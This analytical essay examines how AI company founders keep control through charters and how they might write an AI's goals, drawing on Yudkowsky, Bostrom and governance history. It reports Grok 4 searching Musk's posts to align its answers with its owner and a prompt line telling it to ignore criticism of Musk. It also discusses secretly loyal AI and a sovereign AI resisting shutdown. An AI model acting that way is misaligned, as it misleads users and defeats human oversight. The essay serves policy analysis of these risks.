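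A quarter of the votes would have given Musk something close to a veto in some disputes, though he could still lose others and the board could still dismiss him. Gerut noted that Tesla's bylaws required the support of two-thirds of all outstanding shares for certain kinds of shareholder votes. If Musk opposed such a proposal with 13% of the shares, it would need about 77% of everyone else's shares to pass. If he had 25%, it would need 89%, and many small shareholders never vote.

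Tesla's board formed a committee to address the demand after Musk raised the possibility of pursuing interests that would give him more influence, according to the pay consultancy Meridian Compensation Partners (2025). Robyn Denholm, Tesla's chair, said in an interview the company filed with regulators that "it's actually about the voting influence", rather than the money. On 6 November 2025, shareholders approved an award to Musk of up to about 12% of the company's shares over ten years, with more than 75% of votes cast in favor. He earns the shares in stages if Tesla meets targets that include a market value of $8.5 trillion. He can vote each block as soon as he earns it, years before he owns it outright.

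Musk's wish to stay removable counts for less because he did not hold to it at SpaceX, where he could write the rules. Tesla had looked for a way to give him supervoting shares and concluded that a listed company could not create them for him. SpaceX had not yet listed, so it could choose its terms. Less than a year after Musk told Tesla's investors that they should be able to throw him out, SpaceX, which by then owned xAI, adopted a clause that stops anyone from dismissing him without his own votes.

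Tesla and SpaceX might need different rules, since settling Mars takes longer than selling cars. But if Musk thinks someone should be able to remove him in case he goes mad, that reason applies at least as strongly to the company trying to build AGI.

### Grok and its owner's opinions

In July 2025, days after xAI released its Grok 4 model, users noticed that it sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering contested questions. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, asked it for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Its log showed that it searched X, Musk's social network, for his posts on the subject before answering "Israel". TechCrunch saw similar behaviour when it asked about immigration.

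Willison checked Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before each conversation. He found an instruction to look for sources representing all sides of controversial subjects, but none to consult Musk. When he asked whom "one" should support, instead of whom Grok supported, Grok no longer searched for Musk's posts. He guessed that Grok had information about who made it and who owned that company, and that a request for its own opinion therefore led it to look for Musk's.

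xAI gave nearly the same explanation a few days later. If a user asked Grok what it thought, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, and then searched for what xAI or Musk had said so that it could align itself with the company. xAI changed the prompt and published the new version, which told Grok to base its answers on independent analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

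Nothing public shows that anybody at xAI intended Grok 4 to defer to Musk. The system prompt contained no instruction to do so, the behaviour varied with the wording of the question, and xAI wrote an instruction against it after people complained. But training also shapes a model, and xAI has not published the data or scoring it used to train Grok 4, so an outsider can't rule out that training encouraged the deference.

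In an earlier case, in February 2025, users found that Grok's prompt contained an instruction to ignore sources which said that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, blamed an employee who had made the change without asking, and the company removed it. If that account is right, Musk did not order the change, but someone on his staff thought it was a good idea. Employees who want to please a controlling founder may write his interests into an AI without being told to.

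The July episode is probably more worrying for anyone who hopes to keep a founder's views out of an AI, because it may have happened without any such decision. Grok deferred to the company's owner until somebody wrote a rule against it. The consequences were small, since a chatbot gave a few slanted answers and anyone could read the log. Users of a more powerful system might not see its reasons until after it had acted, if they saw them at all.

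### Founders who gave something up

Several AI founders have accepted less money or less power than they could have asked for. The table shows what they gave up and what happened afterwards.

| Concession | What happened |
|---|---|
| Brockman and Sutskever offer to give up equity and be "easily firable", September 2017 | Musk ended the talks the same day |
| Musk declines a stake in OpenAI's for-profit arm, from 2019 | He made an unsolicited $97 billion offer for control of OpenAI in 2025 |
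| Altman works under a board that can dismiss him, from 2019 | The board dismissed him in November 2023, and he was back in five days |
| Altman holds no direct equity in OpenAI | By his account, still true in May 2026 |
| Anthropic's founders promise a trust the right to elect most of the board, 2023 | The trust still has the right, but the founders took most of the general vote in 2026 |

Altman's lack of equity has lasted longer than any other concession that a founder has fully carried out. He has an indirect interest through Y Combinator, the start-up investor he used to run, and he testified that he gave early employees equity interests of his own worth several times his $3.75 million donation. His lack of equity is decent evidence that he didn't run OpenAI mainly for the money, but much weaker evidence about control. By the cost-bearing test, a founder who owns nothing bears none of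 the loss when he stays too long, so any value he places on the job is enough to make him want to keep it.

Musk's refusal is harder to interpret. Michigan Public (2026) reported that he explained it by saying a nonprofit should not have shareholders and that Altman's offer of a stake "felt like a bribe". That may be sincere, but he had asked for a majority stake in 2017 and later turned down a minority one, which is also what he would have done if he valued equity mainly for the control it brings.

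For more than four years, Altman made a real concession by accepting a board that could dismiss him. In June 2023, he told a Bloomberg conference that nobody should trust any one person with this technology and that it was important that the board could fire him. The board fired him five months later. By then Sutskever, who had asked in 2017 why Altman wanted the title so much, had compiled a 52-page document about Altman's conduct. The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reported Sutskever's testimony that this conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal". Former directors also testified that Altman had resisted the board's oversight. Even so, he was out of the job for less than a week, and this is the only time a board has used this power against the head of a leading AI company.

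Anthropic's founders gave up more formal control, and for longer. They had no extra votes for their first five years and let trustees choose their own successors. In November 2025, Dario Amodei told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that he was deeply uncomfortable with a few companies and a few people making the decisions about AI, and that this was why he wanted regulation. A year later, he and six colleagues held a majority of the general vote through Founder LLC. He could reply that the trust still elects most of the directors and that seven people are better than one. But Anthropic's charter can't supply regulation, and the founders' voting share moved power towards the kind of small group he had said he was uncomfortable with.

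Altman's position has been more consistent in public. According to Fortune (2026), he testified that one reason for starting the company was a belief that no single person, however well-meaning, should control AGI. The first plans of OpenAI's founders included a version of this idea. In a November 2015 email to Musk, Altman proposed a five-person board with two outsiders, whose consent OpenAI would need before it released any technology that might endanger humanity. The three insiders would still have outnumbered the outsiders and would have helped elect them.

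### Motive

The emails are fairly good evidence that at least some AI founders see control of the company as control of the AI. In 2017, all four founders discussed majority control of OpenAI's board as if it might one day decide what happened to the world, and three of them refused to let Musk have it partly for that reason. Musk's remark about the robot army shows that he still thought this way eight years later.

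Founders' reasons for wanting control are less clear. Musk seems to value votes more than money. This could be because he enjoys being in charge or because he thinks other people would make terrible mistakes. He gave the second reason at Tesla, and Altman, who has good reason to criticize him, gave a similar explanation of Musk's motives. Sutskever and Brockman thought the reason mattered less than the structure, since a man with good intentions could still change his mind once he had absolute control.

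Every founder in these exchanges was quicker to see the danger in someone else's control than in their own. Musk feared Hassabis, while Sutskever and Brockman feared Musk. Sutskever later turned against Altman. Musk's plan failed in 2017 because the others had skills he needed and could say no. xAI's staff also had skills he needed, but he controlled the company from the start, and no co-founder seems to have been in a position to refuse him.

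This evidence does not support a confident estimate of how AI founders in general would behave. The 2017 emails involve four people but only one negotiation, and most of the other evidence is about Musk. Even if four founders chosen at random had all sought control, that would not show that most founders do, because the same result would occur about one time in twenty if only 47% of founders wanted control. The four in the emails were not chosen at random, and they did not all ask for the same thing.

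The founders whose private messages became public are the ones who ended up in court, since founders who share control amicably don't usually have to hand over their emails. Anthropic's seven founders have never sued one another, so nobody outside the company knows what they wrote to each other in 2026 when they decided to take 50.1% of the vote. Hassabis, whom Musk feared most, sold DeepMind in 2014 to Google, where he still works and where the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold the votes. There are no comparable public emails about what he wanted or what Page and Brin would do with a general AI.

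## What would founders write if they wrote an AI's goals as they write charters?

The founders who argued over OpenAI in 2017 bargained about shares and board seats, and none of them drafted the AI's goals. Corporate charters offer a way to guess what they might have written. Each device that founders use to control a company has a rough counterpart in an AI's goals, though some counterparts would give founders far more power than others.

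### Charter devices as instructions to an AI

The clauses in this table are invented examples.

| Charter device | Counterpart in an AI's goals | Example clause |
|---|---|---|
| Supervoting shares | Extra weight for the builders' wishes | "Count each founder's wishes as those of a billion people." |
| Removal lock | A named person whom the AI always obeys | "Obey Jane Smith, and ignore anyone who claims to have replaced her." |
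| Veto | Sole power to change the goals | "Change these goals when the founders tell you to, and at no other time." |
| Sunset clause | Authority that expires | "Stop taking the founders' instructions on 1 January 2040." |
| Profit cap | A limit on the builders' share of the gains | "Once the company's owners have received $1 trillion, divide all further gains equally among everyone alive." |
| Benefit trust | An independent body that must approve changes | "Accept a change to these goals only if four of the seven trustees approve it." |

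Ordinary ten-vote shares would give founders almost no control here because there are so many other voters. If seven founders had ten votes each and everyone else on Earth had one, the founders would have 70 votes out of about 8 billion. Even with a billion votes each, they would have about 47% of the total. A fixed percentage works for any number of voters, so founders who wanted to decide what an AI pursued would do better to copy the 50.1% that Anthropic's founders hold.

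The removal lock suits an AI that takes orders. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom saw nothing implausible in a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person) whose highest goal was to serve humanity "or some particular human" and which had no desire to rebel. SpaceX's lock keeps Musk in his job, but his staff can still refuse an instruction, whereas an AI that always obeyed Jane Smith would not. The clause would also have to name who the AI obeys if she dies or loses her judgment, since otherwise it might have nobody to obey, or might go on obeying someone who could no longer think clearly.

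An expiry date on a founder's control might hold better in an AI than in a charter. Directors and judges have to carry out a company's sunset clause, whereas an AI that had really adopted the clause would carry it out itself. But a founder with sole power to change the AI's goals could delete the date before it arrived. That power is the strongest device in the table, because its holder can add any of the others later and remove any that limit him.

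*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) develops a version of the profit cap in which AI companies commit in advance to donate a large part of any extremely large profits. The forum entry *Windfall Clause* credits Bostrom with the idea. A company can renegotiate such a promise when it starts to cost money, as OpenAI's cap shows. A limit in the AI's goals would be harder to renegotiate, unless the founders could amend it. Under the example clause, if an AI produced $100 trillion, the owners would keep $1 trillion and everyone alive would get about $12,000. But the limit applies only to what the builders receive, so they could accept it and still make all the decisions.

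Trustees could restrain those decisions if the builders could neither choose the trustees nor overrule them. An AI would also have to tell a real approval from one that was forged or given under threat. A company's lawyers can usually do this, but nobody has had to build it into an AI's goals.

### Yudkowsky's case against a larger vote for programmers

The argument that builders should get no special say is older than OpenAI, xAI or Anthropic. Eliezer Yudkowsky made it in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), which he wrote for a small research institute that hoped to build a safe superintelligence itself. In his example, a man called Fred must choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred picks box A because he thinks the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Fred's decision is A, but his volition, Yudkowsky's term for what he would choose if he knew the facts, is B.

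Yudkowsky wanted an AI to make the same kind of correction for all of humanity. It would estimate what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster" and had grown up further together. It would act where those wishes broadly agreed and hold back where they conflicted or where it could not predict them.

Under this goal, a programmer's wishes count as much as anyone else's. Yudkowsky called the programmers "ordinary shmucks" and saw no reason to give them a larger vote. He worried that programmers who wrote their own moral principles into a powerful AI would also write in their mistakes, which later generations might be unable to correct. He thought that if he set down ten rights himself, he would get at least three wrong. He also worried that people would have a reason to fight over the first superintelligence if its programmers could decide whom it served.

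Yudkowsky also proposed a test of fairness, using an imaginary man called Dennis who thinks it only fair that he should own the world. He asked what advice other people would give a programmer about Dennis, and deleted the adviser's own name from every answer. Advisers then can't say "give the world to me", and hardly any want to say "give it to Dennis", so their advice has to be general.

To apply the test to himself, Yudkowsky imagined al-Qaeda programmers who could build such an AI and were afraid of getting it wrong. They ask what they would tell an atheist American Jew who was building one. He would ignore advice to follow the Qur'an, so they need advice he might accept, such as not to trust his present judgment and to count everyone's wishes. They then see that they should follow the same advice. Yudkowsky decided to take the advice he would give them.

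Founders would recommend few of their own control provisions to a rival. Musk asked for four of the seven seats on a board, but he presumably would not have advised Demis Hassabis to do the same, because he feared an AI dictatorship under Hassabis.

Yudkowsky did leave the programmers some power, writing that "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." They could refuse to launch, or appoint a "Last Judge", a tolerant person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer yes or no. He measured their influence in bits, where one bit is one yes-or-no choice. The judge has one bit, and programmers who may try three designs and keep the one they like have log₂ 3, or about 1.6. He thought that trying sixteen designs to find a good one would be a sign of incompetence. Once the programmers had launched the AI for good, they would have no special role. A founder with a lasting power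 of amendment can keep making choices without limit, and thirty yes-or-no choices are enough to pick one future out of a billion.

Yudkowsky also rejected an arrangement a little like a benefit trust, in which programmers set their own criteria for wisdom and kindness and the AI picks leaders who meet them. He thought this would be "taking over the world by proxy". The objection has some force against Anthropic's trust, because Anthropic's board chose the first trustees. But trustees who only approve or reject changes have much less power than leaders who decide what the AI should do.

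Yudkowsky's proposal also has serious problems. If 80% of people turned out to be selfish even after the AI corrected for ignorance and haste, they might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. He admitted this was a real possibility but still refused to include a bill of rights because it would impose his own views. He wanted the Last Judge to catch such a result. A founder could reasonably disagree and protect minorities in the first draft. That would give the founder's judgment more influence than Yudkowsky allowed, without making the founder a dictator.

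Equal treatment also depends on details that most people would never read. In Yudkowsky's scheme, it takes less agreement to prevent the AI from doing something than to have it do something, and a strong preference among 10% of people might cancel a weak one among 60%. A founder with a tenth of the total weight could block a lot he disliked, though he could not make the AI do what he wanted.

Nobody knew how to build what Yudkowsky proposed, and he warned that he might abandon the idea within a year. He also accepted that the programmers' choices would have large effects whatever they did, because somebody has to define what counts as a person's corrected wish. So not adopting his proposal does not show that a founder wants power. In a later restatement, *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky kept to the narrower point that builders should not give an AI a list of things they happen to think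 are good ideas.

### Bostrom on the people who pay for the AI

Bostrom took up Yudkowsky's proposal ten years later and paid more attention to the builders' sponsors. The chapter *Choosing the criteria for choosing* in his *Superintelligence* deals with several excuses they might use to leave out other people's wishes.

One argument is that whoever funds the AI deserves to own the result. Bostrom thought this was probably false, because the project that launches the first superintelligence puts everyone else at enormous risk and so owes them compensation. The amount is so large that it can only be met by giving everyone a stake in the gains. The usual argument for giving shareholders the vote also counts against the funders' claim, because everyone on Earth would stand to gain or lose from a superintelligence as shareholders do from a company.

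Another excuse for leaving people out is that many have cruel or base wishes, so counting them would ruin the future. Bostrom didn't dismiss this worry, but he suspected that the people quickest to exclude others might have more darkness in them than most. Founders who describe themselves as unusually fit to guard a mission make a milder version of the same excuse.

A builder could also ask for extra influence as a reward, which Bostrom called incentive wrapping. The goals might give extra weight to the wishes of those who helped the project succeed, in proportion to how much they had raised its chances. This resembles the argument that founders deserve supervoting shares because they built the company. Bostrom noted that the arrangement could make success more likely but would compromise the goal. He added that a superintelligence could reward everyone, not only staff, according to what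 they deserved, perhaps including people who had died. He left the ethics of the idea open.

*Superintelligence 28*, the notes of an online reading group on the book, describes the common good principle he proposed to counter this. Under this principle, people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. The best time to agree on it is early, while nobody knows who will be ahead. One member of the group replied that everyone would support the principle beforehand, but that whoever gained an advantage would be unlikely to share it.

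The principle covers who should benefit, but not who decides what counts as a benefit or who may amend the goals later. A founder could therefore sign it sincerely and still keep 50.1% of the votes.

Vague wording would leave even more to the writers. Bostrom considered telling an AI to be nice, and noticed that the word has several unintended meanings, such as being fussy. The AI would have to work out what the programmers had in mind, so the instruction to do what they meant would provide nearly all the guidance. A judge interprets the words in a dispute over a charter, but if an AI's goals told it to interpret "the benefit of humanity" as the writers intended, the writers' views would settle the hard cases, even if no clause mentioned their power.

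### The cost-bearing test without buyers

The cost-bearing test compares what control is worth to a founder with his share of the losses it causes. When the company lists its shares, a lower share price can make him pay for the rest of those losses. Nobody buys shares in an AI's goals, so bad goals have no share price of their own to lower, and they might even raise the company's. Outside shareholders lose when a charter favours the founder, but if an AI favoured its builder's company over the rest of the world, they would gain along with him, so the people who bargain hardest over charters could side with him.

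Most of the loss would also fall on people outside the company. Suppose that biased goals cost the company C and cost the public X, spread evenly over N people. If control is worth B to a founder who owns a fraction e of the company, he gains when

B > eC + X/N

Suppose a founder owns 10% of a company that loses $10 billion, while the world's 8 billion people lose $8 trillion, split equally. He bears $1 billion of the company's loss and $1,000 of the public's. The public loses 800 times as much as the company, but its loss adds only a millionth to his own.

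These figures leave out his conscience, which could matter a lot. If he valued a stranger's dollar at even a tenth of a cent of his own money, the public's loss would matter to him as much as losing $8 billion himself, eight times his loss as an owner. A founder with a little concern for strangers would turn down many bargains that a selfish one would accept. But this helps only if he recognises the harm. If he believes that his control makes the world safer, he will think X is negative, and the more he cares about strangers, the harder he will try to keep control.

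Some losses, such as death, can't be divided among people. Suppose a hasty launch has a 1% chance of killing everyone. The founder bears his own risk of death in full and might accept it for a large enough reward, as people accept dangerous jobs for higher pay. But he would also be accepting it on behalf of 8 billion others, most of whom would get little or nothing in return. The expected loss would be 80 million lives.

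B may also be much larger for an AI than for any company, because control of an AI that could reshape economies might bring power over rival companies and governments. Since B is larger and the founder's share of the loss is smaller, the test predicts stronger entrenchment in an AI's goals than in any charter, unless something other than self-interest restrains him.

Competition can remove even the small cost that he does bear. In the chapter on strategy that follows *Choosing the criteria for choosing*, Bostrom imagines a technology with a small benefit for its inventors and a larger harm for everyone. An inventor who is certain that somebody else will build it anyway may conclude that the harm is coming whatever he does, so he might as well have the benefit. In the formula, C and X become zero, and any prize is enough. Bostrom noted that a largely altruistic person could reason like this,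 but answered that it still matters who develops a technology, when and in what circumstances. Founders tend to agree, though they usually take this as a reason why they should be the ones in control.

### When staff can no longer refuse

So far, founders have needed other people's cooperation, whatever their charters allowed. This gave OpenAI's staff power in 2023, although they used it to bring a founder back. In *AI-enabled coups*, a report for the research group Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that advanced AI could do the work of the people whose cooperation is now needed, letting a small group, or even one person, seize power in a country, including an established democracy. According to Forethought's summary, the people most likely to try are the leaders of the most advanced AI projects, heads of state and military officials.

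The forum version of *AI-enabled coups* points out that even dictators currently depend on other people, because armies need soldiers and governments need officials, who can refuse an order or carry it out badly. The first risk the report describes is an AI workforce loyal only to an institution's leaders. The clause about obeying Jane Smith would create such a workforce if a company or an army used an AI with that clause for most of its work.

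Its second concern is AI with secret loyalties, which have no close equivalent in charters. SpaceX had to publish its removal lock before it could sell shares, so the Council of Institutional Investors could object. Anthropic's unpublished trust agreement is the nearest parallel, but outsiders know that it exists. If someone trained an AI to favour its builder and left this out of the published goals, people might find out only when it acted. No written instruction seems to have caused Grok's searches for Musk's opinions, which suggests that published goals can be an incomplete guide to an AI's behaviour even when nobody is hiding anything.

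The third danger is that a few people might keep the most powerful systems for themselves, including ones better than any human expert at strategy, persuasion or attacking computer networks. A founder who controls the company can decide who uses its best model, so he could limit access to himself and his allies even if the AI's written goals were perfectly fair.

Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects adopt and enforce rules against misuse, check their systems for hidden loyalties, and share the most capable ones with several parties. They also want governments to oversee these projects more closely and to buy AI for critical systems from more than one independent supplier.

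The report argues about systems more capable than those that existed when it was written, and a founder's wish for votes is no evidence that he wants to overthrow a government. The report matters here because it describes what modest-looking clauses could lead to. A removal lock at a company protects one job, but if the same lock were written into an AI that had replaced most of the staff, the people who might have said no would also be gone.

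### Would founders share power anyway?

One reason to doubt that founders would write such clauses is that extra money matters less to people as they get richer. *Superintelligence 28* notes that this should make a fair division easier to agree on. Suppose a founder has $10 billion and values every doubling of his wealth equally. If his AI produced gains of $1,000 trillion and he took 1%, he would have about $10 trillion, or ten doublings. If he took everything, he would have nearly seventeen. So even if failure left him no poorer than before, he should prefer a certain 1% to a gamble on the whole unless the gamble had at least a 60% chance of success.

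This is a good reason to expect founders to share money, and many of them already do. But Zuckerberg and Anthropic's founders, who pledged to give away most of their shares, also arranged, or tried to arrange, to keep their votes. Wealth loses value smoothly, but a founder who goes from 51% of the votes to 49% may lose most of their control at once. A founder with a grand moral vision may also be harder to satisfy than a greedy one, because some goals always need more resources. *Superintelligence 25*, from the same reading group, gives the example of someone who thinks the world is better the more happy people it contains, and who would always want to create more.

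A founder might also choose fair goals just to avoid conflict with rivals, since governments and competing companies might sabotage or attack a project that planned to serve only its builders. Yudkowsky and Bostrom both hoped that fair goals would reduce such conflict. Under Yudkowsky's proposal, people with opposite beliefs could each expect the AI to side with them, because each thinks that better-informed people would agree with him.

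Opposition from rivals would probably discourage the crudest clauses, such as "obey the founders". But rivals can object only to what they can see, and "the founders may amend these goals" sounds far less alarming. Rivals may also respond to a threat by racing. The reading group's notes describe how each project may then cut back on safety to improve its chance of finishing first, which would make founders less willing to wait for outsiders' approval. Even fair goals may not prevent conflict. Bostrom expected that some groups would fight a project with impartial goals because they doubted it would work as promised.

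Founders could also keep control of a company so that they can write impartial goals. This objection is harder to answer, because somebody has to write the first version, and a board that answered to investors might write a worse one. But an impartial formula can also go terribly wrong. Bostrom imagined an AI that could take only morally permissible actions. If morality turned out to require always producing the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering, the AI might convert everything it could reach, including people, into machinery for producing pleasure. Bostrom would have preferred to set aside one galaxy for humans. Given the risk of such a result, almost anyone would want a person to have the power to stop the AI.

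Both writers accept some control to prevent a disaster. Bostrom thought it wise, on balance, to have a separate AI predict the outcome before launch. A reviewer could then reject the plan, but after a few rejections the project would end. This limit would let her prevent a disaster without adjusting the future to her taste. He worried that a preview might also weaken the sponsors' commitment once they saw what they would give up. *Superintelligence 25* argues that this worry is badly out of proportion, because sponsors who demand a bigger share are a much smaller problem than an AI that destroys the world.

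An honest founder has good reasons to keep control until launch, and to keep the power to stop the AI. Those reasons don't justify a permanent, unshared power to rewrite its goals. Founders who wanted control only for safety would be willing to write down when it ends and let somebody else enforce the date. Green and Zuckerberg both backed away from limits they had once accepted. Whitehead called it hubris to treat "individual judgment" as the last line of defence against this technology, and a founder who kept a permanent power to amend the AI's goals would be doing that.

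### The likeliest wording

Suppose the founders of a leading AI company can make their AI adopt the goals they write, without anyone else's consent to the wording. If they write those goals as founders have written charters, they will most likely promise that the AI will serve all of humanity, but keep the power to amend that promise for themselves or for a body they can overrule.

The companies that wrote the most public-spirited documents support this forecast. Google's and Anthropic's founders both promised to serve the public and kept or took extra votes for themselves. OpenAI is a partial exception because its founders took no extra votes, but the company dropped its cap on investors' returns once the cap looked likely to limit them.

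The cost-bearing test explains why founders would keep the power of amendment and give up the other devices. Giving their own wishes extra weight would be embarrassing to publish and would give rivals something to fight over. Founders could promise a generous limit on their own gains without giving up much, since wealth matters less to people who already have a lot of it. A power of amendment would lose them almost no public support, because everyone agrees that a first draft will contain mistakes, and it would let them reclaim whatever they gave up elsewhere.

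A clause that names one person is less likely overall, but how unlikely depends on the company. Seven founders who share a vote would have trouble agreeing on a name. At SpaceX, which owns xAI, one man already has a removal lock and the charter names him, so it might seem natural to write his name into an AI's goals too.

The forecast is uncertain for two reasons. Nearly all the charters come from companies that needed investors' money, and founders who didn't need it might ask for much more control, or might ask for less because they had nobody to fear. The forecast also assumes an AI whose goals can still be changed. If founders launched a sovereign AI with goals they couldn't amend, they would have to put everything they cared about into the first version, and they would be much more tempted to write themselves into it.

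The forecast would look wrong if founders let an outside body they had not chosen and could not overrule decide every change to the goals, including any change to that body's power to decide. No founder in the charter record has gone that far. OpenAI's founders came closest in 2019, when they left the final say to a board on which they were a minority.

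## Which checks on charter writers would also bind those who write an AI's goals?

Founders who write a charter still need investors to fund the company, a stock exchange to list it, courts to enforce the charter and staff to carry it out, and any of them can refuse. Builders who write an AI's goals need many of the same people and institutions today, but a more capable AI would make some of them unnecessary.

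### Buyers and customers

Investors can refuse to buy shares or can offer a lower price for them. In 2019, the office-rental company WeWork planned to go public with a share structure that gave its founder, Adam Neumann, twenty votes per share. Investors doubted both the business and his power over it. Within weeks, WeWork cut his votes, he resigned as chief executive, and the company shelved the listing.

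Buyers did not punish Anthropic in this way. Anthropic stated in its filing that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote, as Lichtenberg reported. They still paid $83 a share, and *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) gives a closing price of $88.91 on the second day of trading. Some buyers were also suppliers. Broadcom, which bought about $1 billion of the stock, sells Anthropic computing equipment and offers financing to help pay for it. Broadcom expects payment for the equipment whoever holds the votes, so it presumably had less reason to bargain over them.

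Past returns gave investors little reason to refuse shares with weak votes. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that technology companies listing with more than one share class since 1980 beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Buyers may have paid less for shares with weak votes, in which case the check was working through the price, or the strongest companies may have been the ones that could insist on unequal votes.

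Customers are the nearest equivalent to share buyers as a check on those who write an AI's goals. Popular AI (2026) observed in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that buying Anthropic's shares or paying for a subscription leaves largely the same people in charge of Claude's rules. Customers can still switch to another model, and a business would have good reason to do so if its AI assistant kept recommending the developer's own products. But a share buyer gets a prospectus and can sue if it is false, while a customer gets no comparable account of how a company trained its model. Customers may also never notice a slight bias, even if it costs them a great deal in total.

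The threat of losing customers would stop working as a check if one company's AI were so far ahead that its customers couldn't realistically leave. It would also stop working if the AI could earn its owner enough money without those customers, for example by trading or running businesses itself.

### Index and exchange rules

Index funds hold every company in an index, so a company left out of an index loses a large group of automatic buyers. In 2017, Snap, the maker of Snapchat, sold the public only non-voting shares. The Council of Institutional Investors and others then lobbied the index providers to keep such companies out, according to Davis Polk's *S&P Dow Jones reopens its indices to companies with multiple share classes* (2023). That summer, FTSE Russell announced that it would exclude companies with low or no voting rights. Days later, S&P barred companies with several share classes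 from joining the S&P 500 and related indices, according to IR Impact's *Industry view* (2017). Investment Executive reported that existing members could stay, so Google and Facebook kept their places.

S&P's bar lasted less than six years. S&P Dow Jones Indices (2023) readmitted companies with several share classes that April, after consulting the market.

In June 2026, S&P refused to shorten its twelve-month wait for new companies, or to waive its rules on profits and publicly traded shares, to let SpaceX into an index early. But Nasdaq had cut the wait for its main index to fifteen trading days and FTSE Russell had cut its own to five, according to The Straits Times' *SpaceX, other mega IPOs denied fast index entry by S&P* (2026). None of these rules concerned shareholders' voting rights.

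The exchanges' rule against reducing existing shareholders' votes has lasted much longer, since 1994. One likely reason is that the American exchanges adopted it together, so a founder could not escape it by listing on a different one. S&P acted alone on its main indices, and an index that leaves out large companies is less useful to the people who pay for it.

Cloud providers, insurers or government buyers could refuse to deal with any AI whose goals favour its builder. They would probably have to act together, as the exchanges did, because a firm that refused alone would lose business to the others. They would also have to act early, because once an AI is valuable enough, every member of such an agreement has a reason to make an exception for it.

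### Courts and regulators

Courts have stopped founders more often than share buyers have. A lawsuit ended Facebook's first plan for non-voting shares, and a Delaware judge blocked Cloudflare's. But founders have learned to limit this risk in advance. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* (2026), by law professor Mohsen Manesh, describes how SpaceX reproduced the features of federal securities litigation in private arbitration, except for the class action.

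If a founder trained his company's AI to favour his other businesses at the company's expense, shareholders could sue him, much as they can over an unfair deal between two of his companies. But if he trained it to favour the company at everyone else's expense, the shareholders would have lost nothing and would have no claim. Members of the public would need a law that let them sue, and evidence of how he had trained the model.

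Regulators and public lawsuits can protect people who are not shareholders. For years, Meta pushed back against shareholder activists who raised children's safety at its annual meetings, where Zuckerberg holds most of the votes. In August 2026, it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, The Straits Times reported. That is roughly an eighth of what Meta expects to spend this year on data centres and other equipment. The settlement got a result that shareholder proposals had not, but only long after activists had raised the problem. The two attorneys general who set conditions for OpenAI's restructuring were able to act before it happened, because OpenAI could not go ahead unless they chose not to sue.

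Court orders and fines work on people. If a judge ordered a company to retrain a biased model, its engineers would have to comply or risk punishment. A judge can also dissolve a company that breaks the law. But a sovereign AI would obey the judge only if its goals required it to, and it might resist being shut down, since it could achieve almost any goal better by continuing to run. Legal checks therefore have to take effect before launch, when courts and regulators know least about what the AI will do.

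### Employees

OpenAI's staff reversed the board's decision to dismiss Altman in 2023. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) recounts that their letter also named two people they wanted as directors, one of whom, Bret Taylor, became chairman. But the staff used their power on behalf of the chief executive and rejected the argument that OpenAI was moving too fast for safety.

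Employees may be more useful as witnesses, because a company's engineers are better placed than anyone outside to notice that they are training a model to favour its owner. If fifty people have to know about a secret instruction, and each independently has a 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. If AI systems did most of the work and only three people had to know, the chance would be about 6%.

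This check weakens as AI takes over the work of training AI, so it could fail well before anyone builds a sovereign AI. Company filings would show nothing unusual, because the founders' formal powers would not have changed.

### Death and departure

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield, the founders of Ben & Jerry's, kept control through dual-class shares after the company listed in 1984, according to Fried and Reiter. They lost their votes when Unilever bought the company, but the independent board set up in the sale defended Ben & Jerry's social mission for more than two decades.

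Anthropic's founders have arranged something similar, since the trust's share can outlast their own.

A founder's death would end his authority over an AI only if its goals were written that way. Otherwise, the AI could keep following his recorded instructions, or its own estimate of what he would have wanted. A board devoted to a dead founder's wishes changes over time as new members join and interpret those wishes differently, but an AI with fixed goals need not change. Unilever could escape Ben & Jerry's board by parting with the company, but people who disliked a sovereign AI's goals might have no similar way to escape them.

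### The White House accord and state law

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term his administration now uses for AI. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Musk signed for xAI and Brockman for OpenAI, alongside Google, Anthropic, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia. Musk and Brockman had bargained with each other over control of OpenAI in 2017.

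Each company promised four layers of oversight: controls that monitor its models during training and use, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board that receives the reports. The accord is voluntary, and Trump called it morally binding.

None of the four layers covers who decides what a model should pursue, or who may change that. The companies promised to ensure that their technology "behaves as intended" (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). Zuckerberg said the public should have confidence that it works "in the way that we intend" (The Hitavada, *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’*, 2026). An auditor who applied this standard would have to pass an AI that favoured its founder, if the founder intended it to.

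The accord could still catch some kinds of bias. For example, an auditor might have found the instruction in Grok's prompt to ignore criticism of Musk, which xAI said an employee had added without asking. The accord therefore helps protect against bias that staff add without permission or that arises by accident, but it does little to protect the public from bias the company intends.

The auditors may also not be very independent. Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted that the accord provides for no common auditor or testing method. Each company can hire its own auditor, and at Meta and SpaceX the founder can replace most of the directors who would receive the reports.

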